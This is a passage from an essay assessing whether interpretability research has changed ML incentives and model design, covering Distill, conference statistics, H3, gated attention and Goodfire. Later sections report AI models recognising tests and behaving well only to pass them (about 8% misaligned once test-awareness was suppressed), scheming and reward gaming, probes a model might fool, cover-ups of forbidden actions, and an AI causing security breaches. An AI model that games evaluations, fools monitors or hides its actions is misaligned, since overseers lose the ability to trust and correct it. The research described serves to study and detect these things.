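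Critics also complained that *Distill* published too many articles by its own editors and served to promote them. The editors replied that very few people make interactive scientific articles, so the same people naturally wrote for the journal and ran it. An independent editor handled the editors' submissions, and the team had turned away several that it thought valuable, purely to avoid the appearance of corruption. The editors thought their articles were a good thing about *Distill*, and suspected that happy readers who said nothing outnumbered the critics.

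This is a fair defence of the editors' motives, but it doesn't help the adapter, because a committee that cannot judge an unusual article itself has to rely on the journal's independence. *Zoom In*, the most influential statement of Olah's programme, came out in a journal he had co-founded. The editors drew a similar conclusion and recommended that most authors publish on their own websites, where nobody would assume the work had been independently reviewed.

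They still thought *Distill* had done a lot of good, though not by being a journal. Its main role behind the scenes had been mentoring authors, and it gave collaborators from different institutions a neutral place to publish. Olah also valued it as an example of how good explanations could be if people tried very hard, and as a place for experiments in publishing. In one experiment, researchers responded to a disputed paper by writing articles about it instead of ordinary reviews, and some spent months on them. The notice also describes burnout among the volunteers, which the editors blamed partly on *Distill*'s conflicting goals.

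### What machine learning papers claim

Academic credit could have changed by other means after 2021. There seem to be no published figures on how often hiring or tenure committees reward interpretability work, so the evidence has to come from papers and citations.

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) provide the best baseline in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took 100 of the most cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019, and marked every sentence in the main framing sections that presented something as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalisation in 89% and novelty in 77%. Authors usually reported good scores on several datasets as evidence that a method generalised, so the top two values overlap. They also used words such as "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher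 accuracy. These findings support what Hubinger reported about the field in 2019, at least for its most cited work, although a paper's stated values are only indirect evidence of what gets its author hired.

*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values, one of which was understanding a phenomenon or grounding work in theory. Computer vision, the field in which Olah's team did the Circuits work, stood out for performance, generalisability and novelty. Understanding became more prominent over the decade in interdisciplinary fields such as computational biology, but so did performance. In AI fields, seven of the ten values became more common, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to authors stating their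 values more explicitly. The data end too early to show much effect from recent interpretability work.

There are newer figures on benchmarks. Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper for ICML, counted abstracts at major AI conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that the share using the phrase "state-of-the-art" was frequently above 30%. Some of those abstracts may only be describing earlier models. Oh then took ten public leaderboards and compared up to 20 of the top models on each, two at a time. The model with the better average passed if it met three conditions:

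- Its lead was more than a fifth as large as the typical variation in that lead from task to task.
- It won on more than 60% of the tasks.
- It kept its lead unless someone removed more than a fifth of the tasks.

In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one of these tests. On a well-known set of exam questions in 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, where claims to be the best matter most. Oh accepts benchmarks and asks only that authors word their claims more carefully. If every conference adopted the proposal, researchers would still compete for the same scores but would describe the results more honestly.

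Many researchers now use a language model to grade the systems they are comparing. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) audited 227 papers from 2024 to 2026 that did this. Among the papers to which each question applied, about 20% reported repeating the evaluation and 46% gave any measure of uncertainty. Another language model extracted this information from the papers and agreed with human checks about 88% of the time. Small leads are hard to interpret without error bars, though the results may still be correct.

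None of these studies repeats an earlier one closely enough to measure a trend from 2019 to 2026. They do show that competition for scores is still common and often careless, and they give no sign that understanding has replaced performance as the field's main value.

### More interpretability papers

Interpretability has grown quickly. The main conferences now host a workshop on mechanistic interpretability, as research in the style of Circuits is now usually called, and this is the field's clearest gain in visibility. The 2025 meeting drew over 600 people, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026).

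The last of these figures overstates the growth in serious research. Arditi and colleagues, who chaired the programme, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it contributed. They ran every submission through a detector of AI-written text and found much more of it than in earlier years. The share of papers with a single author rose from 9% in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and these papers looked more AI-written than average. Olah had expected interpretability to suit people without large computers, but the rise in solo work could also come from AI making manuscripts easier to produce. Such manuscripts add to research debt, because readers have to work harder to understand papers that were written with less effort. The best papers were still mostly human work. More than 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged.

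Other AI conferences grew roughly exponentially over the same period, so a rising count does not by itself mean that interpretability makes up a larger share of the field. Judging by titles and abstracts, interpretability aimed at AI safety made up about 1% of the papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted between 2019 and mid-2026. That is far more than in 2019, when such papers hardly existed, but still far from Olah's picture of a field in which a large portion of researchers catalogue what models contain.

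Language research provides the best evidence on whether interpretability work influences other researchers. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) built a citation network of 185,384 papers around two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, and surveyed 138 people in the field. They counted any paper whose main aim was to understand language systems better, including studies that examined only a model's behaviour. The number of these papers at the two conferences rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, the fastest growth of any established track. Most of their citations came from researchers in other areas.

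The influence was weaker on the most cited papers, where it would matter most to Olah's argument. Mosbach and colleagues looked at the 50 most cited papers from outside interpretability and analysis, which mostly introduced popular datasets, models and methods. An automatic citation measure rated 28 of them as not highly influenced by any interpretability or analysis paper, though they often cited such papers. Less cited papers showed more influence. Among 456 outside papers that drew heavily on the best-known interpretability and analysis work, more than a third proposed a new method.

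The survey results are consistent with this. All but five respondents called the research important, and most agreed that without it progress would have been slower but still possible. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect on progress lower than outsiders did, perhaps because they knew average papers, not just famous ones. Nearly a third of respondents thought the research unimportant for engineering large language models. Several rejected judging the work by its usefulness at all, and one wrote, "Without it, we're not doing science." The sample was small, 41% of respondents were doctoral students, and people who care about the subject were probably more likely to answer.

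These results also complicate the claim that machine learning gave no credit for understanding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, credit *Distill* and Circuits with laying the foundation of modern mechanistic interpretability. But they describe a large body of research from 2016 to 2019 that tested what information language models hold internally, much of it by academics who published at ordinary conferences. ACL and EMNLP gave such work its own track in 2020, while *Distill* was still running. In that part of the field, researchers could already build a career on studying models if they wrote conventional papers.

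### Where the new researchers came from

Early mechanistic researchers published mostly on blogs and forums and had little contact with these academics. When the two groups met, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), many language researchers accused the newcomers of rediscovering methods that others had already refined. The newcomers answered that their detailed accounts of mechanisms went deeper. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes the groups as largely merged since then, with the same speakers at their meetings and the word "mechanistic" now applied to almost all interpretability research.

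Many recruits were at the start of their careers. *Mechanistic?* names the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, which began training AI safety researchers in 2021, as a key way in for people from outside machine learning. It also quotes Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech, who noticed that researchers who had not yet started a doctorate were the most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Neel Nanda argued in an interview with Wiblin that the subject had probably become too popular compared with other work on AI alignment. Hubinger described two ways to change the field: producing new researchers and converting established ones. The first seems to have gone better, but much of the recruiting happened through the AI safety community rather than through academic credit.

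Olah had especially hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists. There appears to be no published count of how many have moved into interpretability, or of what share of its researchers trained in either subject. Interpretability does share ideas with neuroscience. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) notes that early work on image models used many concepts and tools from decades of research on vision, and that leading interpretability researchers have called their subject the neuroscience of artificial networks. But machine learning researchers can borrow those tools by reading neuroscience papers, so the overlap doesn't show that neuroscientists have changed fields.

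## Whether understanding models has changed how they are built

Olah expected understanding to spread because seeing inside a model should help researchers learn more from each experiment. A machine learning experiment usually tells the researcher whether the model's error went up or down compared with a baseline. In the comments under *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah put this at one or two bits of feedback, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. He argued that someone who understood the resulting model could learn orders of magnitude more from the same experiment.

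### How much one experiment can teach

Suppose a model has one fault, and there are 1,000 equally likely candidates. If each yes-or-no experiment rules out half of the remaining candidates, about ten experiments will find the fault, because ten halvings reduce 1,024 candidates to one. An inspection that reveals the fault provides the same information in one step. Real experiments are often much less efficient than halving. A researcher who corrects one suspected fault at a time and checks whether the score improves will need about 500 tries on average. The first try provides only about a hundredth of a bit of information, since the answer is almost certain to be no.

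This calculation leaves out effort. Ten overnight training runs may take less work than one inspection that lasts months, as the work on curve detectors did. It also assumes that the inspection reveals what to change, and Olah's own example shows how uncertain that is. InceptionV1 has a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature and geometry, and they all form in one place. Olah's team thought about the model for a long time and concluded that adding neurons there might help the network handle curvature better. Meanwhile, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

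Olah was replying to Steven Byrnes, who had distinguished understanding a trained model from understanding why a design works. Byrnes expected researchers to learn why designs work in any case, because those who did would outcompete those who relied on neural architecture search. But he thought they would come to understand trained models only if people like Olah made it a priority.

If Olah is right that studying trained models can also teach people about design, there should be cases where researchers built a better model because of something they learned by looking inside a trained one. An explanation found after a design has succeeded is weaker evidence, since the researchers could have created the design without it.

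### Checkerboard patterns

In 2019 Olah's best candidate for a success was the *Distill* article *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016). Many image-generating networks of the time left a faint checkerboard pattern on their pictures, most visible in strong colours. The article traced the pattern to deconvolution, an operation that turns a small image into a larger one. Each point in the small image contributes to a patch of the large one, and neighbouring patches overlap.

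The cause is easiest to see in a single row of pixels. If each patch, or kernel, is three pixels wide and starts two pixels after the one before (a stride of two), the patches cover pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 receive two contributions each, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 receive one. In two dimensions these numbers multiply, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. With a kernel four pixels wide and the same stride, the patches cover pixels 1 to 4, 3 to 6 and 5 to 8, and every pixel away from the edges receives two contributions.

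Training could in principle find weights that cancel the unevenness, but it rarely does so completely. Even networks with evenly overlapping patches often learned a milder version of the pattern. Odena and colleagues had the best results when they enlarged the image by repeating its pixels and then applied an ordinary layer. To test their explanation, they changed an image generator's layers step by step. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the patterns repeated every two and every four pixels. With deconvolution only in the last layer, they repeated every two pixels, and without any deconvolution they disappeared. The patterns were visible before training, when the weights were still random, so the training method could not be the main cause.

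Here the explanation led to the better design. But Odena and colleagues found it by working out what an operation does, without reading the weights of a trained network, so in Byrnes's terms they understood a design. The case still supports the feedback argument, because looking at pictures from an untrained network revealed a fault before any training run, and a score might have hidden it. Olah found it striking that the gain lay more in the model doing what people intended than in a better benchmark score.

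### Two changes to language models

Language models provide a closer test. Most of them are transformers, which contain components called attention heads that use information from earlier words. In 2021 and 2022, Olah and others at Anthropic described a type of attention head called an induction head. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current word and make the model more likely to predict the word that followed it.

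Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) drew on this discovery in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, which introduced a language model design called H3. They were working on state space models, which process long texts with less computation by keeping a running summary instead of looking back over the whole text. To find out why these models did worse than transformers, they tested them on artificial tasks, including one that requires the copying induction heads do. The existing models had trouble recalling a particular earlier word and comparing words across the text, so Fu and colleagues designed H3 to do both. H3 came within 0.4 points of a transformer on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A hybrid that kept two attention layers beat the transformer by 1.0 points.

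H3 is the best of these cases for Olah because knowledge of what goes on inside trained models came before the design. The route was still indirect, since other people had found the mechanism in transformers and Fu and colleagues turned it into a test of behaviour. They did not discover the weakness by reading the weights of a state space model.

Researchers found that gated attention worked before they could explain why. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 30 variants of the attention layer in models of up to 15 billion parameters. The most effective change was to add a gate after each attention head that can turn its output down, depending on the current word. This improved scores and made training more stable. When the researchers examined the models to find out why, they saw that the gates were often nearly closed and that the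 models no longer had "attention sinks", the tendency of transformers to direct a lot of attention at the first word, whatever it is. The explanation may help people design future attention layers, but this design came from broad trial and error. Better design also helped interpretability in InceptionV1, which Cammarata found far easier to read after ordinary design changes.

### Choosing what a model learns

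Goodfire, where Cammarata now works, has gone furthest in turning Olah's mechanism into a method. Tom McGrath, who had earlier told Olah's team that their field was pre-paradigmatic, set out the plan in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* in February 2026. He describes current practice as expensive guess-and-check, in which developers train a model, test it, adjust the data or the objective, and train again. Like Olah, he thinks this process wastes information. An expert's comment on an answer contains far more information than a single reward score, and ordinary training discards most of it.

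McGrath's method starts from the gradient, which specifies how a training example would change the model. In his example, a language model trains on texts that do basic maths in the voice of a pirate. Researchers compare the gradient with each feature a sparse autoencoder has found in the model, and get a labelled list of what the model would learn from the texts. The list includes maths and pirate talk, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So". A developer could then keep the maths and reject the rest.

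Deleting the pirate part of the gradient fails because training on the text still rewards pirate talk, so the model learns to produce it another way. McGrath says other algorithms can work. He concedes that developers could also solve this problem with ordinary methods, such as showing the model pairs of answers with and without the accent.

The work on hallucinations, which are false statements a model presents as fact, is a more serious test. Goodfire used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect hallucinations and supply rewards during training. The model could learn to fool the probe, so Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose internals training could not alter. According to McGrath, this method reduced hallucinations and kept working over billions of words and word fragments of training. The probe could still detect hallucinations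 in the trained model, which is good evidence that training had not merely hidden them from it. McGrath gives no figures for the reduction, so it is hard to compare with other methods' results.

A later project applied the same general approach to training data. In September 2026, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models, training data and methods, reported how Goodfire had used them. Goodfire predicted how a stage of training would change a model's behaviour, traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and tested targeted fixes that kept the broader gains in ability.

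This work fits Olah's mechanism better than H3 does, because researchers inspect a particular model and then change how they train it. But it doesn't change the architecture, and McGrath says the techniques can so far shape only relatively simple behaviour. He thinks they are attractive partly because they give interpretability researchers a score to improve, based on whether the tools make training produce the desired result. Researchers who focus on benchmarks may find that argument more persuasive than an appeal to scientific virtue.

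But developers also need interpretability to check the finished model, and a tool they have trained against may no longer be trustworthy. McGrath suggests using tools that take little compute during training and different, more thorough ones for the final check, though he says this is still hypothetical. He also admits that the most successful tools share an assumption about how models represent things, which limits how independent the final check can be.

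### Scale and automated experiments

Developers can also improve models without understanding their insides, most importantly by scaling, which means training a larger model on more data with more computing power. Fitted curves predict fairly well how far the model's error will fall, though not what it will learn. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that the fastest path to more powerful systems will probably continue to reveal little about how they work. H3 and gated attention don't contradict this, since they mostly help developers get more from a given amount of computing power.

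In 2019 Olah named neural architecture search as another formidable competitor. Its successors are AI agents that propose a change, write the code, run the experiment and use the result to choose what to try next. In an early example, *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, Liu, Nan and colleagues (2025) had agents run 1,773 experiments, using 20,000 hours of processor time. They reported 106 new state-of-the-art designs for a form of attention that needs less computation. Olah estimates that each experiment yields one or two bits of information, so the 1,773 experiments yielded at most about 3,500 bits. That is little information for the effort if a person has to run every experiment, but the trade-off is much better if agents do the work.

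Agents can also make models easier to inspect. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists agents' ability to carry out some investigations of models among the field's successes. McGrath expects interpretability agents to do the most thorough checks. If trying changes and inspecting models both become easy, how often a fact about a model's internals shows researchers what to change will matter most. So far, such facts have seldom done this for architectures. Training is more promising, since a finding can point to particular examples in the data.

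### What laboratories use interpretability for

Even if interpretability doesn't change how developers build models, they could use it to check what they have built. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 critique, attacked this hope as well. It began as a response to a long list of ways interpretability might make AI safer, and rejected nearly all of them. It argued that using interpretability to catch a deceptive model was out of reach, that the research was a poor guide to future systems, and that it could give people a false sense of control.

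A contributor to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* found the critique persuasive enough to drop plans for a similar post, but disagreed with parts of it. The contributor thought it gave good reasons to doubt full reverse engineering but applied them too broadly to more modest hopes of understanding a model's internals. The contributor also thought it failed to make clear that some very speculative research is worth doing without a clear plan for how it will become useful. Still, the contributor wanted most research either to show its value on some task, with results that improve over time, or to come with a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful.

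Google DeepMind's interpretability team came to a similar view. On 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues announced that they had turned from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving practical safety problems. Progress towards complete reverse-engineering, both their own and others', had disappointed them. Models had also begun to show behaviour worth investigating, such as signs of scheming and attempts to game their rewards. The team now picks a "proxy task", a test researchers can run on today's models that tracks what they will need from future ones, and tries the simplest methods first.

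Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. Lindsey's team compared its internal activity on a pair of prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a real conversation, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said that the field's attempts at near-complete understanding had been no use here.

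The team had learned a similar lesson from sparse autoencoders. It spent the first half of 2024 trying to make them reproduce models more accurately, and learned little about whether they were useful. Practical tasks were more informative. The researchers' prediction that detectors built from autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data proved mostly false. Autoencoders were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew what they wanted to find.

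Leo Gao does not accept this conclusion. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares fixes that work for unknown reasons to changing the settings of broken software until it runs again. Nobody can tell when such a fix will stop working. The Sonnet example lends some support to this objection. Subtracting the difference only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and without a fuller account of what remained, nobody could know how much misbehaviour was missing from the 8% figure.

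The team's announcement also renewed debate over whether interpretability should be a science. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that planning for impact steers people away from important discoveries, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes in modest steps. A third quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms win acceptance by solving problems that researchers regard as acute, and thought tasks of this kind could therefore help the field mature. This is the best answer to the first objection, provided the tasks test understanding, as some do. In one, researchers give a model a hidden goal and colleagues who don't know it try to find it, much as in the auditing game Olah's team played in 2019.

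*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, by Christopher Potts of Stanford, describes an older doubt, held by sceptics who regard AI as engineering and think that results, rather than analysis, should guide it. Potts also responds to those who doubt that networks can be explained at all. He argues that these systems are closed, deterministic and designed by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things. His argument makes it more reasonable to try to explain networks, but it doesn't show that explanations will lead to better models.

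Anthropic's interpretability team also changed its priorities over the year to December 2026, mostly for practical reasons. Lindsey writes that developers have relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, and that this may become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. The team therefore wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. It also investigates the causes of misbehaviour, including attacks on real computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions, and does basic research on how models think and generalise from their training. The research on generalisation is the most relevant to how Anthropic builds models, because it could help the company anticipate what a training method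 will do. Monitoring and investigation mostly deal with behaviour that a model has already learned.

The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times in the summer of 2026, while staff were trying to understand how OpenAI's AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research, according to a second article in The Information, *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

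OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, is about checking models. It names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will independently evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules that cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Those rules are especially important for Goodfire because OpenAI has considered buying it.
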